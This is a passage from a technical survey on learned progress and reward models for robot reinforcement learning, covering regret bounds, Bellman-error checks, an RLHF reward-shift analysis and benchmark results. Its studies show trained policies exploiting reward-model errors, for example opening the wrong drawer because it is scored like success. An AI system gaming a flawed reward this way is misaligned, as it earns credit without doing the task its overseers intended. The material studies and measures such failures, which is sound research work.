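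and training raises the left-hand side without separating the two terms on the right. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) uses a similar effect on purpose. It concerns errors in a learned simulator's predictions of the next state, and it rewards a policy for the size of those errors. The policy seeks out paths along which the errors accumulate, and engineers can collect new data there. A robot trained on a faulty progress reward makes a comparable search whenever errors are easier to collect than progress, but nobody has asked it to, and its discoveries go into its behaviour instead of into a data set.

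### Differences of scores

How much of this error builds up depends on how scores are converted to rewards. If each reward is the difference between successive scores and there is no discounting, the sum of rewards telescopes to the last score minus the first, as it does under potential-based shaping, and every error in between cancels. Two policies that start in the same state also share the error in the first score, so only the errors in their final states can distort the comparison. If scores are wrong by at most 0.005, the regret is at most 0.01, however many steps the task takes.

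Discounting spoils the cancellation only slightly. Each intermediate error comes back with a small weight of (1 − γ) times the usual discount, and these weights together with the weight of the final error add up to 1. The regret from score errors is therefore still at most 0.01, compared with 1.0 when the robot receives the whole score at every step. (The preference of discounted differences for early progress remains, even with perfect scores.)

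The cancellation also requires the negative differences. Suppose the designer sets them to zero, and camera noise makes the score of a motionless drawer alternate between 0.005 too low and 0.005 too high. The robot then earns 0.01 every second step without moving the drawer. At γ = 0.99, these rewards add up to about 0.50, half the value of the task.

Rewarding the change in predicted progress also leaves two problems unsolved. First, a step forward in a 200-step task adds 0.005 to true progress, while the error in a single difference can be 0.01, so individual rewards may have the wrong sign even though the total is nearly right. The errors largely cancel over many steps, but the learner has to connect actions with later rewards to benefit from this. Second, an error in the value of the final state doesn't cancel. If the model gives 0.9 to a scene with the wrong drawer open, a policy that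 ends there keeps the full 0.9. Potential-based shaping removes the final state's value from the total as well, but it leaves the policy dependent on a separate task reward.

### Choosing the best-looking action

Worst-case bounds allow for errors that fall where they do the most harm. Even when the errors are random, choosing the action with the highest score favours actions that the model overrates.

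Suppose ten actions are equally good, and the model's errors on them are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.05. On average, the largest of the ten errors is 1.54 standard deviations above zero, so the action that looks best is scored about 0.08 too high. In a task that takes 200 perfect steps, the true gain from one step is 0.005, so this error is about fifteen times the progress the model is supposed to detect.

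If one of the ten actions instead advances the task by 0.005 and the other nine do nothing, the robot picks the useful one about 12% of the time, against 10% for a random choice. It would need around 1,700 steps to finish the 200-step task. The model's values could still correlate very closely with progress over a full video, because an error of 0.05 is small compared with the range from 0 to 1, though large compared with the differences between actions available at the same moment.

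The overrating grows slowly as the number of candidates increases. The best-looking of 100 equally good actions is overrated by about 0.125, and the best-looking of 1,000 by about 0.16. Selection is much less of a problem if the candidates differ widely in quality, because a truly good action can outscore a bad one that happens to be overrated.

Selecting the highest estimate can also inflate the value estimates themselves. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, updates the value of an action using the highest estimate among the next actions. With ten equal actions at every state and fresh errors of the same size at every update, each update passes the overestimate of 0.077 back to the previous state, where another is added. The total overestimate x levels off when x = γ(x + 0.077), which gives about 7.6 at γ = 0.99, on a scale where completing the task is worth 1. This inflation can change the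 robot's choices only if it differs between states. It is larger in states with noisier estimates or more near-equal actions, which makes those states more attractive to the robot.

Repeated training can average out errors that change from one attempt to the next, but not errors that depend on the image. If the model overrates images in which the gripper hides the handle from the camera, it will do so whenever the gripper is in that position, and each new attempt reinforces the policy's tendency to move it there.

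### Why a low average error is not enough

Singh and Yee's guarantee holds only if the error is small in every state. Engineers usually know only the average error over recorded attempts, which is a much weaker condition. If 1% of the recordings show a failure that the model overrates by 0.8 and all the other scores are exact, the average error is 0.008. If a policy learns to produce this failure every time, the average error over its own attempts is 0.8.

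The value error that matters is the average over the states that the trained policy visits. *A Linear Programming Relaxation and a Heuristic for the Restless Bandit Problem* (2008) gives a bound of this kind for a scheduling problem. If the value estimates satisfy certain constraints, the loss is at most the average value error divided by (1 − γ), with each state weighted by how often the resulting policy visits it. An engineer cannot compute these weights before choosing the policy, which itself depends on the estimates.

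A general inequality, Cauchy–Schwarz, relates the two averages:

|average error under the policy| ≤ √(C × mean squared error on the recordings)

The coefficient C measures how far the policy has moved from the recordings. Each kind of attempt has a ratio, its frequency under the policy divided by its frequency in the recordings, and C is the average of the squared ratios over the recordings. C is 1 if the frequencies match. For the policy that always produces the 1% failure, C is 0.01 × 100² = 100. The mean squared error is 0.01 × 0.8² = 0.0064, so the bound is √(100 × 0.0064) = 0.8, which equals the error that the policy meets. If the failure never appears in the recordings, C is infinite and the bound doesn't limit the error.

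*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) uses a coefficient of this kind to analyse reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model using a reward model fitted to people's preferences. The paper's bound combines the reward model's error on its training data with a factor for how far the policy is from that data, so the same reward model can be accurate at the start of the policy's training and badly wrong later.

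More recordings from the starting policy may not help. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows that a reward model fitted to the starting policy's outputs becomes statistically inconsistent once the policy has changed, meaning that its parameters do not converge to the right ones for the new policy even as the amount of old data grows. A model that cannot fit everything perfectly fits best where data are plentiful, and the new policy may mostly encounter other situations.

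### A value network can pass its own test and be wrong

Many reinforcement learning algorithms also train a value network on the rewards, and this network can have hidden errors of its own. The usual check is the Bellman error, the difference between the value estimate for a state and the reward plus the discounted estimate for the next state. Engineers can compute it from recorded steps without knowing any true values. Singh and Yee note that if the Bellman error is at most δ in every state, the value error is at most δ/(1 − γ). Substituting this bound into their theorem gives a possible loss of 2γδ/(1 − γ)², or 19,800δ at γ = 0.99. Guaranteeing a loss below 0.1 would then require a Bellman error below about 0.000005 in every state.

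*Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* (Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues, 2022) tested the Bellman error as a check on value estimates, in the simpler task of evaluating a fixed policy. The paper found that the Bellman error reveals little about the size of the value error. At γ = 0.99, a network that overrates everything by 1 has a Bellman error of only 0.01, because the errors on the two sides of the Bellman equation nearly cancel. If the network's errors are instead +1 or −1 at random, the value error is the same size, but the average Bellman error is 1. At this γ, an average Bellman error of 1 is compatible with an average value error anywhere from about 0.5 to 100.

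Missing data weaken the check further. Fujimoto and colleagues give an example with two states and no reward anywhere, so every true value is 0. The data set contains a single step, from the first state to the second. A network that assigns 0.90 to the first state and 0.90/0.99 ≈ 0.91 to the second has a Bellman error of exactly zero on this data set, since 0.90 = 0 + 0.99 × 0.91 (before rounding). The same is true for any other first value, as long as the second is that value divided by 0.99. Only data on what happens after the second state could reveal the error.

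Their experiments on standard benchmarks show the same effect, even with a million recorded steps from the policy being evaluated. Networks trained to minimise the Bellman error directly had a lower Bellman error than networks trained by an iterative method, but a higher value error. The gap grew when the data came from a different policy. A drawer robot's value network could therefore overrate a whole region of states, such as those with the upper drawer open, and still fit every recorded step inside the region well. The inconsistency would appear only at the steps that enter or leave the region.

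### Low test error with high regret

In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) call the general problem an error-regret mismatch, in which the reward model has low error on the data distribution but the policy trained with that model has large regret. They attribute the mismatch mainly to the distribution shift that occurs during policy optimisation.

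They prove that a sufficiently low expected test error guarantees low regret in the worst case. They also prove that for any fixed expected test error, there are realistic data distributions that allow a mismatch, where the error is that low but regret is high. These results are compatible because how low the error must be depends on the data distribution, so an error fixed in advance can be too large for some distributions.

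Suppose a successful attempt should score 1, an attempt that opens the wrong drawer should score 0, and each kind makes up at least 1% of the test data. To score the wrong drawer as high as a success, the model's errors on the two kinds of attempt must total at least 1, which adds at least 0.01 to its average error. A model with an average error below 0.01 therefore ranks them correctly. But if wrong-drawer attempts make up only 0.1% of the data, a model can score them all 1 with an average error of just 0.001. A test error of 0.005 guarantees the correct ranking only in the first case, and an engineer who does not know which failures are rare cannot tell which case applies.

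This limits the positive result's practical use. For a robot that can fail in thousands of ways, the error needed to guarantee low regret may be far lower than a camera-based model can reach. The theorem still supports collecting failures that look like successes, because the same average error is more informative when they make up a larger share of the test data.

Fluri and colleagues then show that similar problems persist with policy regularisation, which RLHF commonly uses to restrain the policy during training. The best-known example is a KL penalty, which reduces the policy's training reward as it moves away from its starting behaviour. This seems like it should help, because the reward model is accurate for a policy that stays near the recordings.

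Consider a policy that chooses among whole kinds of attempt, with a KL penalty of strength β. The best policy under the penalised reward has a simple form:

new share ∝ starting share × exp(score / β)

Suppose the starting policy succeeds in 0.1% of attempts, opens the wrong drawer in 1%, and achieves nothing in the remaining 98.9%. The model correctly gives 1 to successes and 0 to attempts that achieve nothing, but it wrongly gives 1 to attempts that open the wrong drawer. Its average error on recordings of the starting policy is therefore 0.01. With β = 0.1, the trained policy opens the wrong drawer in about 91% of attempts and succeeds in 9%. With correct scores and the same β, it would succeed in 96%.

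A stronger penalty cannot reduce wrong-drawer attempts without also reducing successes. At β = 1, the policy opens the wrong drawer in 2.7% of attempts and succeeds in under 0.3%. The penalty compares each attempt with the starting policy, which opened the wrong drawer ten times as often as the right one. As long as the model gives both outcomes the same score, no value of β changes that ratio.

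## What do current progress models get wrong?

A KL penalty cannot correct a progress model that gives the wrong drawer the same score as the right one. Ordinary test videos reveal little about how often current models make such errors, because most show successful demonstrations in which the robot moves, time passes, the object reaches its goal and the camera has a clear view. A model can do well on such videos by following any one of these cues, whether or not it measures the task state.

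RRM-Bench-1K, the benchmark in the survey by Liang and colleagues, collects executions in which the cues conflict. Its 1,117 videos cover 52 tasks on five kinds of robot. Learned policies controlled the robots in every video, so the failures are ones that policies produce. Of the 27 models Liang and colleagues tested, 19 were built to judge robots and seven are general-purpose vision-language models, such as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The last, Jev 1.14, returns probabilities over fixed answers instead of text.

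### Four kinds of misleading video

The benchmark groups its difficult cases into four suites:

- Motion without effect: the robot wipes with an empty gripper, or presses a switch that does not flip.
- A broken constraint: the robot grasps, carries and releases an object without trouble, but it is the wrong object or the wrong destination.
- An achievement later lost: the robot shelves a book and then knocks the shelf over.
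- A missing view: the camera does not show the part of the scene that decides whether the task succeeded.

In the first two suites, a good model should score a failed attempt below a successful one at the same task. When progress is lost, the score should drop at that moment. When a view is missing, the model's output should indicate that progress cannot be judged.

### Labels that withdraw credit

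For each task, annotators write down the conditions that earn credit, then mark the time of every completion, failed attempt, loss and recovery in the video. A program turns these marks into a score over time. If a condition has to persist, such as a book standing on a shelf, the program adds credit when the robot meets it and removes the credit when it no longer holds. If the task only requires an action, the credit stays after the robot moves on.

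In one video, a robot putting books back sweeps a shelved book and the shelf off the table after 19.6 seconds, and the label falls to 0. For comparison, Liang and colleagues also computed a score that adds up completed actions and never subtracts anything, which ends at 0.25 for this video. The label and this score end at different values in more than a third of the executions.

If a progress model misses a setback, difference rewards can count the same work twice, as they do when the designer sets negative rewards to zero. Suppose a robot has shelved two of four books, for a score of 0.5, and knocks one down. If the score stays at 0.5 and then rises to 0.75 when the robot reshelves the book, the robot receives a reward of 0.25 for no net progress.

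### How falling F1 works

Liang and colleagues sample the label and the model's score once per second and check whether they move in the same direction. They use only steps on which the label changes. There are 17,381 of these, and the label falls on 1,702 of them, or 9.8%. Three quantities describe how well a model detects the falls:

precision = correctly predicted falls / all predicted falls

recall = correctly predicted falls / all real falls

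falling F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Robometer predicts falls in progress with a precision of 0.181 and a recall of 0.263, which gives it a falling F1 of 0.214. A model that predicted a fall on every step would have a precision of 0.098, a recall of 1 and a falling F1 of 0.178. Five of the 18 specialised models that work with a single camera have a falling F1 below 0.178.

The measure penalizes models that give no credit until an attempt succeeds. About half of the falls in the label (863) come at the end of failed attempts, because the label rises temporarily during an attempt and falls back when the attempt fails. If a model's score never rose during the attempt, it doesn't need to fall, but the measure still counts the unchanged score as a miss. Another 704 falls follow a drop or a failed release, 66 follow the loss of something already achieved, 54 follow a placement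 at the wrong destination, and 15 follow an action that had no effect. The results for each cause are easier to interpret than the overall figure.

How the models are run also affects their scores. Liang and colleagues gave Robometer eight evenly spaced frames from each video and interpolated between its eight scores. The median video lasts about 15 seconds, so its frames are about two seconds apart, and the gaps are wider in longer videos, so a brief setback can fall between frames.

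### High VOC with few detected setbacks

A model that returns only the elapsed time has a perfect VOC but a falling F1 of zero, because its score never decreases. Trained models also combine a high VOC with a low falling F1, though the gap is less extreme. In the table, the specialised models used a single camera, and the two general-purpose models received the whole video in order.

| Model | VOC | Tau-a | Falling F1 |
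|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Elapsed time only | 1.000 | 0 | 0 |
| RoboReward-4B | 0.807 | 0.314 | 0.072 |
| PRIMO-R1-7B | 0.828 | 0.285 | 0.154 |
| Robometer-4B | 0.832 | 0.473 | 0.214 |
| RynnValue-4B | 0.459 | 0.419 | 0.235 |
| Flora-Rewarder-27B | 0.915 | 0.572 | 0.252 |
| VLAC-Cut-30B | 0.695 | 0.261 | 0.272 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.929 | 0.646 | 0.354 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.898 | 0.695 | 0.366 |

RoboReward-4B, by Lee and colleagues, has the fourth-highest VOC of the specialised models but detects only about one setback in 23. It gives whole-number grades from 1 to 5, so a loss of progress smaller than one grade can leave the grade unchanged, and its output stays the same on 73% of steps. Flora-Rewarder also grades from 1 to 5, but Liang and colleagues averaged the grades, weighted by the model's predicted probabilities, so its output can change by small amounts. This probably explains part of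 its higher falling F1, though Flora-Rewarder is also much larger.

Most specialised models make the opposite error and predict setbacks that did not happen. The median model predicts a drop in progress on 25% of the steps where the task is advancing. The rate is higher for ProcVLM (34%) and SOLE-R1 (31%), even though both reason about the task before giving a score. If a designer turned these scores into difference rewards, a quarter to a third of the useful steps would earn a negative reward.

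GPT-6.1 Sol has the best falling F1, at 0.366. About 74% of the falls it predicts are real, but it finds only 24% of all falls. When Liang and colleagues instead showed it two frames at a time, one second apart, it found 36% of the falls, but only 33% of its predicted falls were real. All seven general-purpose models showed this trade-off, so falling F1 depends on both the model and how it is queried.

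VOC's rank correlation with falling F1 is 0.71 across the seven general-purpose models but only 0.38 across the 18 specialised models. In 52 of the 153 possible pairs of specialised models, the model with the higher VOC has the lower falling F1. Ma and colleagues recommend VOC for tasks in which the frames of an expert demonstration have only one possible order. Wiping and stirring do not meet this condition because they repeat the same motions.

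Liang and colleagues also tested directly whether scores follow time or task state, using 131 executions in which the label falls at some point or ends below completion. For 17 of the 27 models, the score correlated more strongly with elapsed time than with the label on most of these executions. This was true of Robometer's scores on 75% of the executions and of GPT-6.1 Sol's on 39%. The median difference between the two correlations was at most 0.05 for every model, so scores often follow time more closely than the label, but usually only slightly.

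### Wrong destinations and motion without effect

General-purpose models hardly react when a robot puts an object in the wrong place. On the 54 steps with a wrong placement, they predicted that progress fell 4–35% of the time when given two frames at a time, and 0–6% of the time when given the whole video. Each of these rates is at most four percentage points above the same model's overall rate of predicting falls. After a drop or a failed release, the models predict a fall in progress 10 to 36 points more often than usual. Liang and colleagues suggest that a drop looks like a setback, whereas a wrong placement looks like progress unless the model checks the destination against the instruction. In one video, a robot released a product into the wrong basket and Claude Opus 5.5 raised its score to full progress.

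Specialised models do somewhat better. Robometer detected about a third of the wrong placements, 19 percentage points above its usual rate, but no specialised model detected more than half.

Many specialised models' scores also depend little on how much the instruction requires. Liang and colleagues compared scores for each full instruction and a narrower one at a moment when the robot had completed only the narrower task, which should therefore score higher. General-purpose models that received the whole video scored it higher in 68–90% of the comparisons, but the four Robo-Dopamine models did so in only 29–38%. A model that can't distinguish part of a task from the whole is also unlikely to detect that the robot has put an object in the wrong basket.

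Models make similar mistakes when a robot's motion has no effect. In one video, a robot went through the motion of watering a plant without watering it. Liang and colleagues plotted nine models' scores for this video, and six held steady or rose after the failed watering.

To measure false credit, Liang and colleagues counted how many of 34 failed executions from these two suites reached the median final score of completed executions of the same task. The share was 3% for Flora-Rewarder, 6% for GPT-6.1 Sol and 9% for Robometer, but 50% for VLAC-Cut and 72% for VLAC-8B, an earlier and smaller model. Robometer's result is surprisingly good, since in the drawer study it could barely separate successes from attempts that opened the upper drawer. But 9% of 34 is three executions, spread over different tasks. Such a sample can easily miss an error that occurs every time in one scene, and a policy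 that trains in that scene will encounter that error constantly.

### Achievements that are later lost

Models respond more clearly when a robot undoes something it has already achieved. Robometer detected 55% of these falls, 40 points above its usual rate, and one Robo-Dopamine model detected 68%. RoboReward detected none. VLAC-Cut, the best specialised model on falling F1, detected only 15%, so a model with a good overall score can still be weak in the case that lets a policy gain reward by undoing and redoing work. The evidence is thin because all 66 falls come from seven executions.

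When the robot in the book video knocked the shelf over, the progress scores from five of the nine models that Liang and colleagues plotted dropped to 0.05 or below. Flora-Rewarder's score stayed near 0.5, and the scores from PRIMO-R1 and VLAC-Cut ended higher than before the shelf fell.

### Hidden views

Liang and colleagues also scored the same executions from cameras that showed the decisive part of the scene and from cameras that hid some or all of it. The poorer view lowered Macro-F1 (the average of the F1 for rises and the F1 for falls) for 24 of 26 models, by as much as 0.129. In one successful execution, a robot put a bottle opener into a drawer. Claude Opus 5.5's final progress score was 1.00 from the front camera, which showed the placement, and 0.04 from the wrist camera, which did not. A robot trained on the wrist-camera score would get almost no reward for a correct placement.

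None of the models could answer that the evidence was insufficient. On 22 videos that showed nothing of the task, six of the seven general-purpose models predicted a rise in progress on 55–99% of the steps when they compared two frames. This was partly because the prompt required an answer of +1 or −1. When the same models scored whole videos, where they could repeat a score, they returned almost constant values.

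Additional cameras help if the model can combine them. On videos with three cameras, the four Robo-Dopamine models gained 0.07 to 0.10 in Macro-F1. GPT-6.1 Sol's F1 for detecting falling progress rose from 0.348 to 0.514 when it compared frames from three synchronised cameras instead of one, the largest improvement in setback detection in the study.

### Ranking whole executions

The same models are much better at judging how an attempt ended. Liang and colleagues took 28 tasks whose executions differed in final completion and picked the execution with the highest final score for each task. This was the most complete execution in 85% of cases with GPT-6.1 Sol and 75% with Flora-Rewarder, compared with 44% for a random pick.

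Final scores also work well as a filter. When Liang and colleagues kept the top 10% of all executions by final score, 100% of those kept using Robometer's scores were fully complete, compared with 93% for RoboReward and 47% for a random selection. RoboReward can filter this well while missing nearly every setback because the filter uses only the last score. A mid-attempt setback makes no difference if the robot recovers, and if it doesn't, the final images often show its effects.

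TOPReward ranked the most complete execution first in only 38% of cases, which is worse than chance. The test rescaled its scores so that the minimum became 0 and the maximum became 1. If this was done separately for each video, a failed attempt with a rising score would end at 1, and the rescaling would explain part of the poor result.

Ranking attempts also becomes harder when quality matters as well as completion. *Position: Good Embodied Reward Models Need Bad Behavior Data* (Tian, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) compared three reward models with human judgements of real robot attempts. The models were ReWiND, which learns from successful demonstrations and altered copies of them; Robo-Dopamine; and Ma and colleagues' method with GPT-5 as the vision-language model. On pick-and-place tasks, the models ranked pairs of attempts the same way people did in 72–77% of cases. On tool-use tasks, such as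 erasing a whiteboard, agreement fell to 52–62%, compared with 50% for guessing.

Some of the disagreement may come from how Tian and colleagues turned scores into a ranking. They added up the scores of all frames, so an attempt gets a higher total if it is long or reaches a high score early. If a successful attempt has T frames and each frame t gets a perfect score of t/T, the total is (T + 1)/2, so a success that takes twice as long gets about twice the total. Liang and colleagues avoided this problem by using final scores.

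The sum cannot explain the errors that Tian and colleagues found in individual videos. In one, a robot was told to lift a lid and put it on the table without hitting a bowl. It hit the bowl with the lid, and all three models still gave high scores. In another, a robot spilled nuts outside the plate while pouring them, and two of the models kept raising their scores. Both robots were getting closer to the end of the task, and a model that measures only progress does not subtract anything for the damage.

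### How training labels produce the faults

Poor camera views explain only part of these errors. Even on views that showed enough to judge the task, the best single-camera model in the direct comparison had a Macro-F1 of 0.618, compared with about 0.47 for always predicting a rise. Model size also matters little. Within a series, the larger model's Macro-F1 was between 0.007 lower and 0.027 higher than the smaller one's. Liang and colleagues point to several causes, including what the models learn from, how they represent the task and how engineers query them. The training labels can explain many of the errors described above.

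Time labels keep rising when the robot pauses or makes a mistake. *Beyond Monotonic Progress* (2026) points out that this happens even in successful demonstrations, because people who control a robot by hand hesitate, make mistakes and try again. A network trained on these labels learns to count a missed grasp as progress.

*RynnValue* (2026) takes its time labels from more than 7,000 hours of recordings. Its steps to stop the model from counting frames seem to have some effect, since RynnValue-4B's VOC is only 0.459 and it detects about half of all falls. But only 15% of the falls it predicts are real, so weakening the link with time has not made the model an accurate measure of task state.

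Playing videos backwards provides training examples in which progress falls, but real setbacks look different. A reversed video of a placement shows a gripper closing around an object at rest and carrying it back to where it came from. In a real accident, the object slips out of the gripper, falls and perhaps rolls away. A network can learn to recognise the reversed motion without learning what a drop looks like. Robometer trains on both reversed sections and failed attempts, which may be why it detects many lost achievements. It still predicts a rise in progress on 74% of the steps where the task state gets worse.

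*World Value Models for Robotic Manipulation* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) builds its progress model on a world model, a network that learns to predict how a scene will develop. According to Liang and colleagues, the training videos include reversed sections and sections with repeated frames, so the model learns that progress can stop as well as reverse. Wang, Li and colleagues report that it outperformed earlier models on 800 imperfect executions in which people had labelled the progress of each frame. Liang and colleagues did not include it in their comparison, so its falling F1 is unknown.

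RoboReward's training data include two kinds of altered example, but neither requires the network to detect that a robot has put a bottle in the wrong basket. The first is a successful video that ends early and has a lower grade, which trains the network to give less credit to a robot that stops halfway. A robot that uses the wrong basket has completed every motion of a correct attempt. The second pairs a video with an instruction for another task, such as a video of wiping with an instruction to move a bottle. The network can reject that pair by recognising the general activity, but to reject the wrong basket it would have to compare one detail of the scene with one word of the instruction.

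Progress models trained on real failures can still miss them. VLAC-Cut learned from videos with failures, setbacks and recoveries, and it has the highest falling F1 of the specialised models. It still misses most lost achievements and gives half of the failed executions in the first two suites as much credit as a success. The training data probably need to include the particular kind of failure, with labels that identify it. Tian and colleagues found that giving a vision-language model written descriptions of failures hardly changed its agreement with people, but adding videos of the failures improved agreement by about 8% on simple tasks.

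### Errors followed by recovery

Human demonstrations contain few mistakes, so a progress model trained only on them has few examples of the mistakes it will need to detect when a policy controls the robot. *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) presents ReSTEP, a data set of 3,156 episodes of a robot handling parcels or scanning and storing medicine bottles. In the bottle task, 7% of the demonstrations contained a mistake, compared with 73% of the episodes in which a policy controlled the robot and a person stepped in to correct it.

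Annotators marked the frames in which each mistake happened, such as an empty grasp or a dropped object. The progress label falls during those frames and then rises again towards the end of the current stage. If the robot had progress v before a mistake of L frames and had been gaining α per frame, the label falls per frame by

β = min(α, v/L)

Suppose a stage takes the label from 0.25 to 0.50 in 100 frames, and the robot makes a 20-frame mistake after 40 frames. The label has reached 0.35 by then, and during the mistake it falls by 0.0025 per frame to 0.30. It then has to rise by 0.005 per frame over the remaining 40 frames to reach 0.50.

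This label can fall, but the size of the fall still depends on how long the mistake lasted and how fast the robot had been advancing. A failed grasp that changed nothing lowers the label as much as a drop that undid a minute of work, if both last equally long.

The data set also exposes a flaw in VOC, which can penalize a model for correctly reporting lost progress. Suppose true progress on four successive frames is 0.2, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5, because the robot drops an object before the third. A model that returns exactly these values has a VOC of 0.40, computed as a rank correlation. A model that misses the drop and returns 0.2, 0.4, 0.45 and 0.5 has a VOC of 1. Wang, Niu and colleagues therefore compute the rank correlation between a model's scores and their progress label, instead of between the scores and time.

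By this measure, the results are mixed. The paper's own model, REMORA, keeps a memory of earlier frames and chooses the plausible progress value closest to its previous estimate. On the bottle task, it had a lower average error than SARM, an earlier model that divides tasks into stages (0.033 against 0.035), but SARM had a higher rank correlation with the label (0.978 against 0.959). Neither metric is very informative about mistakes, because only 25 of the 120 test episodes contain one. In the parcel task, one in 196 does.

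Every ReSTEP episode ends in success, so the benchmark cannot be used to test whether a model wrongly gives credit for a failed ending. *RoboValue* (2026), another new benchmark, includes both successes and failures. Liang and colleagues describe a test that starts with deliberately introduced failures, where what follows each one depends on whether the robot recovers.

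## What do robot policies learn when they are trained on these scores?

Current progress models miss most setbacks and sometimes give failed attempts full credit, yet robots trained on their scores have improved a great deal. Most of the evidence for this consists of success rates before and after training, which don't show what failures remain. In one set of experiments, the robot opened both the right drawer and the wrong drawer more often after training.

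### Gains on real robots

Lee and colleagues trained a robot arm on two tasks in unfamiliar settings: moving a toy monkey onto a towel and pulling a drawer open. The arm started with a diffusion policy, a network that refines random noise into a stretch of motion. The training method, DSRL, leaves this network unchanged and learns which noise to feed into it, so the robot learns to choose among motions it can already produce. Each attempt lasted at most 70 steps and received one reward at the end, from a person, RoboReward-8B or Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model built for robotics. Training took 6,000 steps, or at least 86 attempts.

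| Source of the reward | Monkey onto towel | Drawer |
|---|---:|---:|
| None (starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward-8B | 50% | 80% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |

Each figure comes from 20 attempts, so 80% and 90% differ by only two attempts. RoboReward's improvements over the starting policy are much too large to be due to chance.

Liang and colleagues, who built Robometer, used the same training method with a larger starting policy. In the bowl task, the success rate rose from 20% to 85% with Robometer and to 55% with RoboReward-4B. They also tried a two-stage task in which the robot had to put corn in a pot and then put the lid on. The reward model determined when the first stage was complete and the second could begin. Success rose from 20% to 70% with Robometer and stayed at 20% with RoboReward-4B. This is a demanding test for RoboReward, which was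 trained to grade finished attempts and here also had to detect when an attempt or a stage was over.

Robometer also helped when the robot had to learn without practice, from a fixed set of expert and clumsy demonstrations. On two tasks, the robot succeeded on average 2.4 times as often with Robometer as with the better of two alternatives, RoboReward-4B and a reward for success alone. Robometer worked best with a discount factor of 0.9, the lowest that Liang and colleagues tried. A low discount factor suits a reward that arrives throughout the attempt, because the value network does not have to predict as far ahead.

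*Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026), an independent study, reports smaller gains. Its policies practised on video from a world model and were then tested in an ordinary simulator. Their average success rate was 43.4% at the start. Training on Robometer's judgements of the generated videos added 7.2 or 9.8 percentage points, depending on the world model. Qwen3-VL, a general-purpose vision-language model, did about as well, adding 6.0 or 11.1 points, even though Robometer's training had included data from these tasks.

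A third reward model in the same study, a success classifier trained on one demonstration of each task, lowered the policies' average success rate by 11.7 or 3.4 points. Wang and colleagues suggest that it had learned what expert demonstrations look like and misclassified the imperfect attempts of a policy in training. They also found that the general-purpose model sometimes scored false successes in the world model's videos as real ones. When they generated each apparent success again with different random noise and discarded it if the new video was scored as a failure, the success rate rose by another two to three points on average.

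### Does false credit or missed credit do more harm?

A reward model can give credit to an attempt that fails or withhold it from one that succeeds. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) concluded in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* that false credit is worse. They trained software agents in three game-like environments, using an older kind of reward model that turns an agent's recent behaviour and an instruction into vectors and gives a reward if the two point in similar directions.

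Adding the learned reward made the agents worse in all three environments. In Minigrid, a set of navigation tasks, agents with only the task reward scored 24.9, while agents that also received one of two versions of the learned reward scored 12.4 and 19.4. Agents with a reward for reaching unfamiliar states scored 55.5, so the tasks were not simply too hard. Huang and colleagues mapped the learned rewards in the game Montezuma's Revenge and found that they were spread over large areas and that the agent earned some for falling off a cliff.

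To separate the effects of missing and false rewards, Huang and colleagues started with a reward that was correct for every subgoal and made two flawed versions. One removed a share of the correct rewards. The other kept them all and added a single reward of 0.1 at a share of the locations on the map. The false rewards lowered the final scores more, but the comparison is uneven. A map has many more locations than subgoals, so the same percentage produces more false rewards than missing ones. Huang and colleagues also warn that their tasks contain very few real rewards, which may exaggerate the harm from false ones. They add that credit for a partly correct attempt can help an agent explore.

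Their theoretical argument treats the learned reward as a forecast of how much reward is still to come. If the forecast is never too high, an existing theorem limits how much reward the trained policy can lose. False credit raises that limit, which allows a larger loss but does not prove that one will occur.

In the Robometer experiments on a real robot, Liang and colleagues report that RoboReward often gave its highest grade when the robot did something unrelated to the instruction, such as picking up the wrong object. The high grade also ended the attempt, so the robot was rewarded for the mistake and lost the chance to correct it. They consider this the main reason the success rate with RoboReward was only 55% on the bowl task, but the success rates alone are not enough to confirm it.

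### Training on the drawer task

Luo and colleagues measured this kind of mistake directly. Their study is a preprint and covers only two tasks, but they repeated most training runs several times and read every outcome from the simulator, which the reward models had no access to. They counted an attempt as a wrong-object failure if the task failed and the upper drawer opened more than 20 mm beyond its starting position.

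They retrained the whole motion-generating part of a diffusion policy, instead of only choosing its noise, and gave one reward at the end of each attempt. For Robometer, the reward was its predicted probability of success in the last frame. For RoboReward-8B, it was the average grade, weighted by the model's predicted probabilities and rescaled to run from 0 to 1. As a control, other runs used the simulator's completion signal, which is how far the middle drawer was open at the end, divided by 54 mm and capped at 1. The table gives the changes in percentage points, measured over 512 test attempts per policy. The starting rates were 17.2% for successes and 14.1% for wrong-object failures.

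| Reward | Change in successes | Change in wrong-object failures |
|---|---:|---:|
| Simulator's completion signal | +13.9 | +1.6 |
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Robometer's published recipe | +5.7 | +11.1 |

The 95% intervals extend about three to five points either way, so the 1.6-point increase under the completion signal could be chance, but the increases under the learned rewards could not. Including a later repetition, there were eight runs with each of Robometer and the completion signal. The smallest increase in wrong-object failures was 7.4 points with Robometer, and the largest with the completion signal was 4.1. The policies in both groups had moved about equally far from the starting policy, so the larger increase with Robometer was not simply due to larger policy changes.

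Robometer's recipe uses the progress score as well as the success prediction. Its step penalty is 1, so a robot that stalls at a progress score of 0.9 loses 0.1 per step. The recipe rewards passing the success test early, because that ends the attempt. In a separate set of drawer attempts, 89% of wrong-object failures passed the test, compared with 73% of successes. Wrong-object failures also passed it sooner, at step 236 on average compared with step 295 for successes, so opening the wrong drawer avoided about 60 steps of penalties.

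Some of the additional successes were also less valuable than they look, because the robot had partly learned to open drawers in general. Over the eight Robometer runs, successes rose by 10.0 points, but about half of this increase came from attempts in which the robot opened both drawers. Successes in which the robot left the upper drawer alone rose by 4.8 points, compared with 10.8 under the completion signal.

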